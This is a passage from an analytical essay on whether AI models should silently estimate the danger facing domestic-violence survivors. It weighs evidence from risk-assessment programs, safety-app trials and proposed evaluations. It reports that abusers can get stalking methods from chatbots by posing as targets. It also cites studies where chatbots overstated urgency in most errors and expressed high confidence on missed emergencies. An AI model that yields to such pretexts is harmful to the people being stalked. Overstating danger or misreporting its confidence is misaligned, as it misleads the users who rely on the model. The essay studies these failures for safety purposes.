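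As an invented example, suppose a killing takes 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, from a woman's life, and an action prevents 1% of the killings that would otherwise happen. Then *e* × *L* is about 3,500 hours. Multiplying that by the flagged woman's risk gives about two hours, and by the unflagged woman's risk, about five minutes. The action is worth giving to everyone if it takes less than five minutes of a woman's time or imposes a burden she would find equally unwelcome, to no one if the burden exceeds two hours, and only to women the rating flags if it falls in between.

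Every reply to a disclosure should include a hotline number and a sentence saying that strangulation can cause injury without leaving a mark and that the abused person should see a doctor. Each takes a few seconds to read. The hotline can also help with housing, money and court orders, so it is useful even if it doesn't prevent a killing. The medical advice would be sound even if the abuser never touched the person again.

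Campbell and colleagues found that choking no longer predicted murder on its own once they accounted for other factors, including threats. But the assistant usually doesn't know about the threats, and choking is informative when it is the only fact available. Advising a woman to see a doctor also carries a risk, because in many US states the visit may lead to a police report. Telling her this lets her choose, but it may also put her off going. In a Kentucky study that Vølstad and colleagues describe, 64% of women in shelters said that knowing about the reporting law would have made them less likely to see a doctor or nurse. Briefly telling her that she can ask a clinic about its reporting rules before giving details seems a reasonable compromise.

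She could lose far more than two hours if the assistant presses her to take a more drastic step, such as leaving tonight, cutting off contact or calling the police. A rating based on a few typed facts doesn't justify that pressure. For a hurried departure, *e* might even be negative, because leaving could bring on the attack it is meant to prevent. If so, a higher *p* makes the advice worse. None of this applies to a woman who writes that he is breaking down the door, since anyone reading her message can see that she needs the emergency services.

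### How far the result depends on the numbers

Nobody knows *e* for a chatbot's warning, and every limit is proportional to it. If the action prevented 10% of killings, the limits would rise to about 50 minutes and 20 hours. A one-hour call with an advocate would fall between the limits at either value of *e*, which counts against the claim that a rating could never matter.

The range also depends on how accurate the rating is and which harm it predicts. The table keeps *e* at 1%. For near-lethal violence, it assumes that 1% of users face an attack within a year, that the assistant is as accurate as the updated DA-5, and that surviving such an attack is a tenth as bad as death.

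| What the rating predicts | Give to everyone if it costs less than | Give to no one if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, best published accuracy | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Killing, weaker of two later tests | 12 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Near-lethal violence, updated DA-5 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 5 hours 30 minutes |

With the weaker accuracy, the range shrinks from both ends. If the rating were pure guesswork, the range would narrow to a single point, about 21 minutes. A rating based on one message about a lease would probably be closer to guesswork.

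Including near-lethal violence widens the range in hours, because it is much more common than killing. This is a fair objection to a calculation based on killings alone. But including it also raises the lower limit of the range. An hour with an advocate is now worth the time even for an unflagged woman, so the assistant should suggest it to everyone. The actions still in the range take half a day, such as going to court for a protection order. Nobody should choose those for a woman based on a message about a lease when an advocate could ask her the missing questions first.

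### Too many warnings

The rule treats each action separately, but a reply has limited room. Ten warnings might each be worth the few seconds they take to read, yet a frightened person might give up on a message containing all ten. Some survivors told Prakash and colleagues that chatbot answers were too long. A developer should therefore also count the attention a sentence takes from the others as a reason to leave it out. That limits the standard message to perhaps three or four sentences.

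Warnings may also lose force with repetition. Each woman sees only her own conversation, so needless warnings to other users don't make hers less effective unless people come to expect the same paragraph from every assistant. The risk is greater within one long conversation. If she asks eight questions about the lease, she doesn't need the strangulation warning eight times. Without estimating her danger, the assistant can give the warning once and return to it if she reports something new, such as a second attack.

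If a chatbot gives every user a helpline number, a woman in danger might wait behind callers who needed a different organisation. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports an account from Emma Pickering of the British charity Refuge, who said chatbots had begun sending people to services without regard to which service suited them. Contacts to Refuge's helpline rose considerably, and many were unsuitable and needed extra triage. Using a danger rating to decide who gets the number would be a poor way to shorten the queue, because it would withhold the number from some of the women who most need it. Asking users which country they are in and what kind of help they want would send fewer people to the wrong service.

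### Tone and order

The best remaining use for a rating is in choices with almost no downside, such as whether to put the warning before or after the lease steps. Such a change also does very little good, so the ratio of its downside to its benefit could easily fall between the two risks.

Suppose putting the warning first prevents one in a thousand of the killings that would otherwise happen, and delays and worries each woman for a minute. The warning should then come first for women whose risk of being killed is above about 1 in 21,000. At the best published accuracy, the risk is 1 in 1,800 for flagged women and 1 in 41,000 for the others, so flagged women should get the warning first and the others should get the lease steps first.

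But using the rating is worth only about 7,000 hours across a million women, or 25 seconds each, compared with putting the warning first for everyone. That gain would have to outweigh the harm of deciding secretly and the damage to trust if users found out. With the weaker accuracy in the table, even an unflagged woman's risk is about 1 in 18,000, which is above the threshold. Everyone should then get the warning first, and the rating adds nothing.

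A graver tone might make a woman in danger take the warning seriously, or it might make her close the chat, and nobody has tested which is more common. The assistant could also decide what to put first based on something she can see in the chat. She mentioned her throat, so the reply can open with one sentence about strangulation and then turn to the lease.

### When the user is a friend

All of this assumes that the person typing is the survivor. Youth Today's *Domestic violence survivors say mandatory reporting laws made their lives worse* (2017) reports that the hotline survey included 3,072 survivors and 454 people seeking help for a friend, so friends made up about one in eight contacts. The proportion among users of general assistants is unknown, but it could be higher, because a friend may have nowhere obvious to ask.

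A friend knows fewer of the facts than the survivor and can act without the survivor's agreement. If a woman writes that her sister's boyfriend choked her sister, an urgent reply might lead her to confront him or call the police that evening. If the alarm was false, her sister would bear most of the harm. Some survivors told Lippy and colleagues they feared that the authorities would bring charges without their consent. In 18 states and Puerto Rico, the law required every adult to report suspected child abuse, so a friend who learned more about the children could also be legally required to report.

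The hotline number and the line about strangulation still work for a friend, but the assistant should also suggest talking to the sister privately before doing anything her boyfriend might notice. The assistant can ask whom the message concerns, whereas a silent rating might attribute the sister's danger to the wrong person.

### When the user is the abuser

An abuser may ask for help openly. Prakash and colleagues also gave the four chatbots forum questions that seemed to come from people planning abuse, such as a request for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. All four could assist an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee, the two built for survivors, answered about two thirds of these questions.

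An abuser may also pose as the survivor. Pickering told McGlynn and colleagues that chatbots which refuse to explain stalking will still reveal its methods if the user claims to be the target and asks for a safety plan. Silent danger triage could make this worse if it gives more detailed advice when it detects more danger signs. A man who types in his partner's story, including the strangulation, would then learn more about where women like her go and how they hide their plans.

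Some abusive men already feed intimate details about a partner into tools like ChatGPT to produce "performance reviews" that shame her, according to 7am's podcast episode *Weaponising AI*. A man who wanted proof that his partner was exaggerating could paste in her account of an argument and show her the chatbot's calm reply, even if he never saw a danger rating.

An assistant can't reliably tell from one message whether a user is a survivor or an abuser, so the safest content is whatever helps a survivor and gives an abuser little. A public hotline number and a sentence saying that strangulation is dangerous both meet that standard. A detailed escape plan doesn't, which is a reason to leave it to an advocate who can speak to the survivor and listen for signs that someone else is there. If the abuser is reading her account on Thursday night, the number and the warning also reveal less to him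 than a reply about her plan to leave on Friday.

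## How advocates use risk tools, and whether that prevents harm

When an advocate rates a survivor's danger, the survivor normally takes part, hears the result and gets help deciding what to do next. A silent estimate by an AI would only change the answer that the woman with the lease receives. So if risk assessment protects people, it matters whether the protection comes from the rating, the conversation around it or the service it leads to.

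### The calendar, the questions and the plan

An advocate using the Danger Assessment begins with Campbell's calendar, on which the woman rates each incident of abuse from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means a slap or push that causes no injury or lasting pain. The woman then answers 20 questions, and the advocate works out the weighted score and discusses it with her.

That discussion leads into safety planning, which means working out what would make her safer whether she stays or leaves. She might hide money and a spare car key, agree on a code word with her family, or ask a neighbour to call the police if they hear violence.

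Women most often need someone's help with the calendar. In the Curitiba study, Evans and colleagues found that nearly half the women had a question about it. One asked whether she could guess the month if she had forgotten the day. Another had left her husband more than a year earlier and remarried, but her ex-husband still threatened to kill her, and she didn't know whether to fill in the calendar. A third couldn't find anything on the scale that matched a man squeezing her finger until it swelled. A trained worker can resolve these questions quickly, and a wrong guess about any of them could change the result.

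### A phone call from the scene

In the Lethality Assessment Program, police use a shortened version of this procedure on emergency calls. The Maryland Network Against Domestic Violence's *Effectiveness of the Lethality Assessment Program* (2022) reports that the network and Campbell developed it because almost a third of murdered women had contacted the police in the year before they died, but only 4% of abused women who were killed had used a hotline or shelter. The program uses the police visit to put women in touch with a service they probably would not have called themselves.

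*The Oklahoma Lethality Assessment Study* (Messing, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps. The officer asks the woman 11 questions where the man can't hear. If her answers indicate a high risk of homicide, the officer tells her so and asks whether she will speak to an advocate. If she agrees, the officer dials the hotline and hands her the phone. The call lasts about ten minutes, according to the *Lethality Assessment Program Oklahoma* page on CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime programs. The advocate repeats the warning, helps her plan for the next few hours and invites her to come in.

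A woman can refuse to talk to the hotline. The officer then calls it anyway, passes on its advice and may ask once more whether she wants to talk. Officers who are worried about a woman can class her as high risk even if her score is too low for that category, as they did for 25 of the 563 high-risk women in the Oklahoma study. The instructions don't mention overruling a high score.

A woman who isn't classed as high risk still hears that partner violence can be dangerous, learns which factors raise the risk of homicide and gets a referral to local services. The officer uses the rating to decide whether to offer her a call on the spot, not whether to give her the safety information. An assistant that rated her silently might use the rating to choose what to leave out.

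Many people rated as high risk don't go on to use support services. Messing and colleagues report that Maryland agencies made 12,108 assessments in 2012 and rated 6,224 people as high risk. Of those, 3,277 spoke to an advocate, and 925 later used a service such as counselling or a shelter. Those 925 were about 15% of the people rated high risk, and some of them might have used a service even without the call to an advocate.

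The officer's warning also overstates the danger, because nearly all women rated high risk survive the year. An assistant that only named the danger sign would avoid that exaggeration.

### When a high rating rations help

In the UK, police officers and other professionals refer cases rated high-risk to a MARAC (multi-agency risk assessment conference), a regular local meeting of police, health, housing, children's and domestic abuse services. The services share what they know about each case and agree on who will do what. The victim doesn't attend, but a specialist adviser speaks for her. Professionals can also refer someone whose checklist score is low. A case should return to the MARAC if there is another incident within a year.

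MARACs depend less on consent than the other two procedures do. The agencies should normally tell the victim about the referral, but they can share information without her consent if they judge the danger serious enough. An assistant has no comparable reason to override her, because it has no agencies to bring in.

The meeting also has limited time, so services use the rating to decide which cases it discusses. A woman who answers "yes" to 13 of the DASH questions may be in as much danger as one who answers "yes" to 14, but only the second reaches the suggested score for a high rating. Police forces also grade similar cases very differently, so a woman's access to the meeting may depend on where she lives. Services accept this unfairness because they can't give everyone their most intensive help. An assistant has no such help to ration, so it can't justify the unfairness in the same way.

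Rationing by risk can work when the help is substantial. *Targeted Interventions for High-Risk Domestic Violence Victims* (Arora, Beberman and colleagues, 2024) studies a Chicago program that gives extra outreach, advocacy and help with prosecution to the victims it judges to be in most danger. Arnold Ventures' *Domestic Violence*, a summary for policymakers, reports that the program reduced homicide by as much as 90% among borderline cases, the victims who could have been either accepted or turned away. The phrase "as much as" suggests that this strikingly large figure is the top of a range.

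Results from England are less encouraging. Using police data, economists found that charging the abuser substantially reduced violent reoffending, but they detected no effect from the risk-assessment process. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Chicago's program adds prosecutors and advocates to a case, whereas a high rating in England may lead to a great deal of help or very little. An assistant that responds to a high rating by rearranging its answer adds less help than either system.

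### The Oklahoma study

Messing and colleagues tested the Lethality Assessment Program in seven Oklahoma police jurisdictions. They recruited 342 high-risk women while officers were still handing out a card with a hotline number. After officers switched to the program, the researchers recruited 563 more, of whom 347 had spoken to an advocate from the scene. They interviewed the women about two weeks after the police visit and tried to reach them again about seven months later.

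The card makes this study especially relevant to chatbots, because a hotline number at the bottom of a reply is much the same thing.

| What the women reported | Got the card | Spoke to an advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or hid his weapons (first interview) | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Used a domestic violence service (first interview) | 21.9% | 30.5% |
| Got a protection order (second interview) | 23.6% | 34.2% |
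| Went somewhere he couldn't find her (second interview) | 34.0% | 40.6% |
| He was somewhere he couldn't reach her, such as jail (second interview) | 31.1% | 45.5% |

Violence fell in both groups, by an average of 34 points among women who got the card and 44 among women who spoke to an advocate, on a scale that combines how often it happened with how severe it was. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the gap was 15 to 17 points, depending on the method. A 17-point gap is equivalent to roughly two beatings, two other occasions of punching and one slap.

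Women who accept a call from an advocate may already be more prepared than others to protect themselves. A fairer comparison therefore includes every woman the officers rated as high risk, whether or not she took the call. In that comparison, the gap was about 13 points, with a range of uncertainty from almost zero to 25.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They didn't assign women at random, and they never reached about half of the women officers referred. About 40% of the women they interviewed had dropped out by the second interview. Women who moved to a shelter were especially hard to reach. Only one participant reported going to a shelter between the interviews, although an advocacy agency in a single jurisdiction recorded 49 women entering shelters after the program's calls. Campbell, who helped create the program, also helped evaluate it.

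The biggest gap for an assistant is that nobody tested the call without the rating. Every woman who spoke to an advocate had first been told she was at high risk, so the study can't show whether the warning helped, or whether ten minutes with an advocate would have helped any abused woman as much. To find out, researchers would need a group in which officers offered the call to every abused woman and rated none of them.

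Garcia-Vergara and colleagues list a study by Richards and colleagues that tested the program in a setting closer to the lease question, with 141 women who were seeking legal aid. It examined whether the program affected the women's awareness of their danger, their readiness to protect themselves and their use of professional services. An assistant might influence all three, but the study was far too small to detect an effect on killings.

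### Maryland's 40% fall

Supporters have claimed much more for Maryland's program. Longreads' *Fighting Back* (2012) reports that domestic violence homicides in the state had dropped by 40% since 2007, and credits the program. The figure covers domestic violence homicides in general, though people sometimes repeat it as a fall in the number of women killed by partners.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the program caused the fall, because policing, gun laws, the economy and the general level of violence may also have changed in those years. The result also depends on the dates chosen, since the program began in 2005 but the count starts in 2007.

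Chance could also produce a fall of this size. If a state averages 40 such killings a year and the underlying risk stays the same, the worst year in a typical decade would have about 50 killings and the best about 30. Anyone who measured from the worst year to the best would find a 40% fall.

Even sympathetic accounts give reasons for caution. First Things' *Screening Out Domestic Violence* (2012) reports that killings halved in Washington, D.C., after police introduced a version of the screen, but that other states had seen nothing like Maryland's decline. A source in the article thought it was too soon to expect one there. The Maryland Network gives a different figure, a 32% drop in deaths between 2008 and 2013. It accepts that the drop "cannot be directly attributed" to the program but says wider use certainly contributed, a claim the drop alone doesn't support.

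Koppa (2024), in *Can information save lives?*, made a much better comparison, between Maryland police agencies that adopted the program earlier and those that adopted it later. A recession or a new state law affects both groups, so comparing them removes much of its influence. Koppa found that the program significantly reduced killings of women by men, mainly killings of girlfriends. Arnold Ventures puts the reduction at 37% to 44%. The Maryland Network reports that an earlier version of the study found no effect on killings of men, which makes a general fall in violence a less likely explanation.

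This is the best evidence that the program saves lives, but the estimate looks too large. Messing and colleagues cite research in which 56% of women killed by partners had called the police in the previous year. If the program reaches only those women, it would have to prevent about 70% of their killings to cut the total by 40%. If the Maryland Network's figure of almost a third is right, preventing all of those killings wouldn't be enough. Koppa also counted women killed by men who weren't their partners, and the program was never meant to prevent those killings. The program might have helped indirectly, for example by making officers take every domestic call more seriously, but a smaller true effect seems more likely.

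*Lethality Assessment Program and Intimate Partner Violence* (Rodriguez-Planas, Roff and Zheng, 2025) compares Delaware, which adopted the program statewide in 2010, with states that hadn't adopted it. The preliminary results show fewer reports of partner violence and fewer killings of women by partners, but no change in serious injuries. Delaware is small, and the paper's figures imply only about seven partner homicides a year before the program, so a few more or fewer deaths would change the homicide result a lot.

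The three studies had different results for nonfatal violence. Women in Oklahoma reported less of it, Koppa found no effect, and police reports of it fell in Delaware. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured violence, since a program that builds trust in the police can lead women to report more assaults to them even as fewer happen.

Legislators are promoting lethality assessments without a firmer answer on whether they prevent harm. Utah now requires police to do them at domestic violence calls, according to NCJA's *How Lethality Assessments Can Help Prevent Domestic Violence*. Capital News Service's *Elfreth legislation seeks to reduce domestic violence homicides nationwide* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would create a national centre to train agencies in the program.

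A rough calculation in Koppa's study suggests that the program prevents killings because women learn about their danger, get help planning for it and then take steps to protect themselves. If that is right, an assistant that hides its estimate withholds information that would lead women to protect themselves. It could still name the danger sign without revealing the estimate, but then the benefit would come from the warning, and the hidden estimate would add little.

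### Software that asks openly

Randomised trials of online safety tools come closest to testing software that assesses danger with the user's knowledge. *A technology-based intervention to improve safety, mental health and empowerment outcomes* describes the best known of these tools, an app called myPlan. Before downloading it, a woman is advised not to use it on a device her partner can access, and she chooses a four-digit code to lock it. Every user immediately gets the same basic plan, which includes calling a hotline, packing a bag and hiding money and papers. The app then invites her to complete the Danger Assessment and set her priorities, so that it can adapt the plan to her.

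The tool grew out of an earlier one called IRIS. According to *Technology‐based and digital interventions for intimate partner violence*, developers tested the first version with 90 English- and Spanish-speaking women in the US. After a single use, the women felt less torn about what to do. That helps someone deciding whether to leave, though feeling surer of her decision doesn't necessarily make her safer.

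*Efficacy of a Web-Based Safety Decision Aid for Women* (Koziol-McLain, Vandal and colleagues, 2018) reports a New Zealand trial that followed 412 women for a year. All had suffered partner violence in the six months before the trial, and many were recruited through an online classified advertisement. Software enrolled the women and randomly assigned them to one of two websites. One site asked about their priorities, took them through the Danger Assessment, showed them their danger level immediately and built an action plan from their answers. The other gave every woman the same list of services and emergency safety plan.

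A developer faces nearly the same choice, between assessing each survivor and giving everyone one good safety message. The main difference is that these women knew about the assessment and answered all the questions, so their assessment should have worked better than a silent guess based on a message about a lease.

For most of the women, the tailored site did no better than the standard page. Among the 299 who weren't Māori, the estimated difference in exposure to violence after 12 months was less than one point, on a scale where the typical woman had started at 84. Among the 113 Māori women, those who used the tailored site scored about 12 points lower than those who used the standard page, with a margin of error from 2 to 23. Averaged across all 412 women, the benefit was roughly 3 points.

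The researchers had planned to analyse Māori women separately, which makes the result more credible than an unplanned finding. But they didn't correct for testing several outcomes and groups, and the sample of 113 was small. The tailored site also differed from the standard one in several ways, so any benefit may have come from the local services it suggested or from thinking about priorities, rather than from the danger score.

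The trial is more reassuring about the risks of asking. More than half the women lived with the partner they were answering questions about, and the researchers recorded no harm linked to the study. At 12 months, 87% of participants were still taking part. But the women had volunteered, and each had an email account that only she could open, so they were safer to ask than someone whose partner reads her phone.

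Results for myPlan itself are similar. *Mobile Apps for the Personal Safety of At-Risk Children and Youth*, a review, describes a year-long trial with college women aged 18 to 24. Violence fell on all four measures whether or not the women had the app. The app group did better on only one measure, reproductive coercion, which includes pressuring a partner to become pregnant. *Help, near and far*, another review, reports that the app lowered suicide risk and improved decisions. In Kenya, women who used a local version for three months were better prepared to protect themselves but no less depressed.

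Friends may benefit too. *Concerned friends of intimate partner violence survivors* reports a trial on 41 US campuses with students who were worried about a friend. After using myPlan once, students felt better prepared to help than those who had seen a standard website. A year later they still felt better prepared, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Some developers have changed where their tools start. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of a web-based healthy relationship tool* (Hegarty, Tarzia and colleagues, 2015) describes I-DECIDE, an Australian site where a woman first considers how healthy her relationship is. That seems a better start for someone who doesn't think of herself as abused, which may be true of many people who mention a partner's behaviour in passing.

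Others have changed the tool's content for women it fitted poorly. *The weWomen Adaptation of myPlan for Abused Immigrant Women*, by Campbell, Sabri and colleagues, draws on interviews with 83 survivors. Many saw their own relatives as protection, while some saw their partner's relatives as a source of danger, so the adapted tool lets a woman make her extended family a priority in her plan. A related study, which Garcia-Vergara and colleagues list, enrolled 1,250 immigrant, refugee and Indigenous women to test weWomen and ourCircle, a version for Indigenous women.

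### What an assistant could copy

An assistant could follow myPlan's order almost exactly, giving basic safety information first and then asking optional questions about danger. It could also help with the calendar, perhaps better than a paper form does, because it could immediately answer a woman who asked whether she could guess the month or which of two partners to include.

The abused woman would see the result and could overrule it herself, but an assistant can't provide a second person to overrule a reassuring score. An officer at the door may see a broken lock or hear how her abuser speaks to her, and an advocate may notice that she goes quiet at one question. An assistant has only her words, and unlike an officer, it can't make sure that her abuser isn't listening when she answers.

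An assistant can reassess her danger only if she comes back. It could then ask what has changed since last time, and should if she mentions a new attack. Sending her a reminder would be riskier, because her abuser might see it on her phone. An advocate can agree with her on a safe number and time to call, and can worry if she doesn't pick up.

The advocate's help offered after a high-risk rating is the hardest part for a conversational AI to copy and probably the most important. In Maryland, only about half of the people rated high risk spoke to an advocate, even with an officer there holding the phone. If an AI just lists a phone number below its instructions about a lease, getting help is harder because the user has to make the call alone and explain everything again.

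A developer could narrow that gap by letting her open a hotline's live chat from within the conversation and choose which of her own words to pass on. This requires no danger rating, so the assistant could offer it to everyone who discloses abuse. But it works only if advocates are available to answer, and the US hotline already offers Ruth to visitors who can't reach one.

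## What evaluation would show an assistant competent

To rate danger silently, an assistant has to find the danger signs in what a survivor types, weigh them, estimate a probability that matches actual outcomes, and give an answer that leaves her better off. It could succeed at any of these steps and fail at the next, so each needs its own test. The cheapest test should come first, because a developer whose assistant can't find the danger signs has no reason to pay for a trial.

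| Test | Data | Measure | Comparators | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Messages that advocates have labelled | Danger signs found, and gaps misread as "no" | Keyword search, a second advocate | More mistakes than the second advocate on any major sign |
| Paired messages | Disclosures that differ in one detail | How often the answer changes when it should, and when it shouldn't | A rule that responds to strangulation alone | Tone or gender changes the answer as much as a danger sign does |
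| Outcomes | Messages linked to what happened within a year | Ranking and calibration, by subgroup | The base rate, the strangulation rule, advocates | No better than the strangulation rule, or probabilities wrong by more than a factor of two in a large subgroup |
| Randomised trial | Survivors who agree to take part | Help-seeking, safety actions, harm | One safety message for everyone, open questions | No clear benefit over either comparator, or more harm |

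There are no agreed pass marks for these tests, so those in the last column are proposals. A developer should publish its own pass marks before it sees any results, so that it can't choose them to fit the results.

The evaluation deliberately compares the assistant with simple baselines, because high overall accuracy would mean little on its own. In the Manchester police data, a rule that predicted no attacks at all had higher overall accuracy than trained officers.

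### Finding the facts in a message

For the extraction test, two advocates would independently read each message and mark every danger sign as "yes", "no" or "not stated". They would also note who the message is about and when each event happened. The right answers to the DA-5's five questions for the lease message are one "yes" and four "not stated". An assistant that answers "no" to the question about weapons has made a mistake, even if he turns out to own none.

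About 200 messages containing a given sign would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within three percentage points. The test set also needs messages that don't involve abuse, including some with misleading words, such as a complaint that the rent is strangling the writer. A keyword search would wrongly flag those, and an assistant that did no better wouldn't be reading for meaning.

Suicide researchers have run a similar test. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 transcripts from a German crisis text line for young people. Four of the service's counsellors and Mixtral, an open language model that is now well out of date, scored each transcript on 16 suicide risk factors. Mixtral's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.97 on whether the young person heard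 voices but only 0.62 on social withdrawal, although the counsellors had largely agreed with one another about social withdrawal. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, so a developer should report results for each danger sign.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the model 30 times on every item. With one style of prompt and the least random setting, it gave the same high-risk verdicts every time, but it identified only 5% of the transcripts that the counsellors had rated "high" and 6% of those rated "very high". Adding worked examples to the prompt raised these figures to 48% and 31%. A developer who tested only for consistency would have preferred the prompt that missed more of the high-risk transcripts.

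The scoring allowed only "present" or "absent", so a risk factor that nobody mentioned counted as absent. This is a bigger problem for a single message about a tenancy, which leaves most risk factors unmentioned, than for a long counselling history.

The counsellors agreed most about the low-risk cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.91 for the low band, 0.63 for the high band and 0.76 for the very high band. Thomas and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote. For abuse messages, it would be better to keep every advocate's answer and check whether the assistant's answer falls outside the range of reasonable readings.

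### Changing one detail

Researchers could adapt Prama and colleagues' gender swaps to vary danger signs instead, changing "throat" to "arm" in the lease message or removing the plan to leave on Friday. They should also make changes that ought not to matter, such as adding spelling mistakes, typing in capitals or apologising for the long message. Before comparing versions, they would need to send each message several times unchanged, because a model's answers vary by chance.

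This test suits outside researchers, who can see an assistant's replies but not its silent estimate. To find out whether an assistant weighs signs together, they could send four versions of the lease message: one that mentions both her throat and leaving on Friday, one that mentions neither, and one that mentions each alone. An assistant that only reacts to individual signs would add a sentence about strangulation when the message mentions her throat and a sentence about leaving when it mentions Friday. If an assistant drops the advice about the landlord only when both signs are present, it is probably judging her overall danger.

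Each language needs its own messages, written by advocates who speak it, because people describe threats differently in different places. The woman in Curitiba whose partner said he would run her over didn't think of that as a threat to kill her. There is little earlier work to build on. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies and found that none had tested chatbots across cultures.

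Danger signs can also be far apart in a conversation. A user might say in her third message that her partner grabbed her throat, and in her thirtieth, after a long discussion of deposits, that she is leaving on Friday. Some test conversations should include an update, such as that he moved abroad yesterday, to check whether the assistant revises its assessment.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) simulated long conversations based on 18 reported cases in which chatbots had contributed to serious harm, such as suicide, psychosis or homicide. They expanded these cases into 2,160 scenarios, varying the user's age, gender and income, and had four models respond as each user's condition worsened in stages. This produced 157,054 pairs of messages and replies. Another model judged that about 37% of the replies it rated had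 made things worse.

The staged conversations and varied users are worth copying, but the study doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a user is in danger from a partner. Its homicide scenarios concern users who might become violent themselves. The judging model also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it couldn't have noticed an assistant forgetting an earlier mention of the throat. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was one of the four models tested, so the scenarios may have been easier for it than real messages would be. In a test for survivors, the judging model would need to see the whole conversation, and advocates would need to check a sample of its verdicts and of the simulated users' messages.

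*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject. It contains 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts, and experts wrote a separate scoring guide for each one. A reply earns points for including important facts and for avoiding harmful ones. The 18 models averaged 82%, but 14% of replies scored below 65%. Asked how to hide a location from an abuser, one model recommended wearing a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Most models also explained how to remove spyware but didn't warn that removing it suddenly could set off violence, so newer models still leave out warnings, as Prakash and colleagues found older ones did.

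HelpBench measures the quality of advice, which any assistant needs whether or not it estimates danger. It can't show that an assistant recognises danger, because the scoring covers only digital safety. A reply that dealt correctly with spyware but ignored a mention of strangulation would lose no points. All the questions are in English, and each gets one reply. Averaging is also the wrong way to score dangerous advice. A test for survivors should fail the whole reply for an error such as telling someone to walk into a shop where her abuser might find her, however well the reply explains phone settings.

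### The cases in the middle

Testing an assistant only on obvious emergencies can make it look competent when it isn't, because an assistant that treated every message as an emergency would get a perfect score. Four therapists wrote the statements for *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), including ten about domestic violence, and chose only ones that were unambiguously very high risk.

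A test that includes milder cases can measure how often chatbots overstate urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. Each chatbot read one long message containing every relevant fact and chose a level. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. But they chose the right level for only 19.6% of the cases that needed assessment within a week, less than the 25% expected from choosing at random. Of all 786 errors, 97% overstated the urgency.

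The chatbots were much better at ranking the cases than at deciding where one level ended and the next began. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's boundaries, accuracy rose without more missed emergencies, at least on reworded versions of the same cases. This suggests that a developer could correct part of the calibration problem if it had trustworthy labels to adjust to. Clinicians disagreed about the middle cases too, so some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

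In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often detected that the person was getting much worse but assigned a lower level because the message didn't mention suicidal intent, current violence or another classic sign. An assistant that did the same with the lease message might rate her danger lower because she hadn't mentioned a gun. The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a developer couldn't rely on a model's confidence rating to flag uncertain assessments.

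Elbarbary and colleagues report the same weakness in older chatbots, which did reasonably well with very low and very high suicide risk but couldn't distinguish the levels in between. But the 11 studies in their review measured different things. The largest counted how often chatbots answered a question directly, and a chatbot can refuse to answer without judging anyone's risk. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that the field needs a shared benchmark, and risk assessment for partner violence needs one at least as much.

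An assistant can also miss danger that a message only hints at. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 cases at three levels of risk. The model's replies included more crisis information as the risk rose, but it missed suicidal thoughts in a case that only hinted at them. People who mention abuse while asking about something else often only hint at it, so a fair test would consist largely of such messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues' messages had a median length of 564 words and left nothing out, so 5.5% is an optimistic estimate of how often an assistant would miss an emergency in a short message about a lease.

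### Why the outcome test needs 2.5 million people

To test whether an assistant can identify the women whose partners will try to kill them, researchers need to know what later happened to the women it assessed. Agreement with advocates can't show this, because the advocates don't know which partners will try either.

Suppose an assistant's true sensitivity is 0.8 and researchers want to measure it to within 0.05, with the usual 95% confidence. The number of killings they need is

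1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

If partners kill 1 in 10,000 of the people who disclose abuse each year, researchers would have to follow about 2.5 million of them for a year to measure what share of the killings the assistant misses. Accepting a margin of error of 10 percentage points would cut this to about 620,000 people, but a result of 20% could then mean that the true share was between 10% and 30%.

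In the United States, 246 is about a quarter of the number of women whom partners kill in a year, and in England and Wales it is more than the number they kill in four years. Only women who had told this particular assistant about the abuse would count, so reaching 246 would take much longer.

Checking the probabilities requires a similar number of deaths. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the setting. To show the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 studies, of 100 patients each, of a covid model whose probabilities were exactly right.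 Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from zero to about 30% by chance alone.

To measure sensitivity equally well for a group that makes up a tenth of users, researchers would need to follow about 25 million people, assuming the same base rate. A direct test on killings is therefore infeasible for men, same-sex couples or speakers of less common languages.

Researchers could analyse only the conversations of everyone who was killed and a random sample of the rest, then use the sampling rate to recover the true base rate. But they would still have to check all 2.5 million people against death records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* lists a US study that worked on this scale, linking about 3.75 million health records to state death records. Hospitals know their patients' names and dates of birth, though,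 while a chatbot developer may have only an email address.

During such a study, the assistant should record its estimates without acting on them and give everyone the same safety information, so that its warnings don't change the outcomes it predicts. This is acceptable only if the standard information is good and the assistant still tells anyone who describes an attack in progress to call the emergency services.

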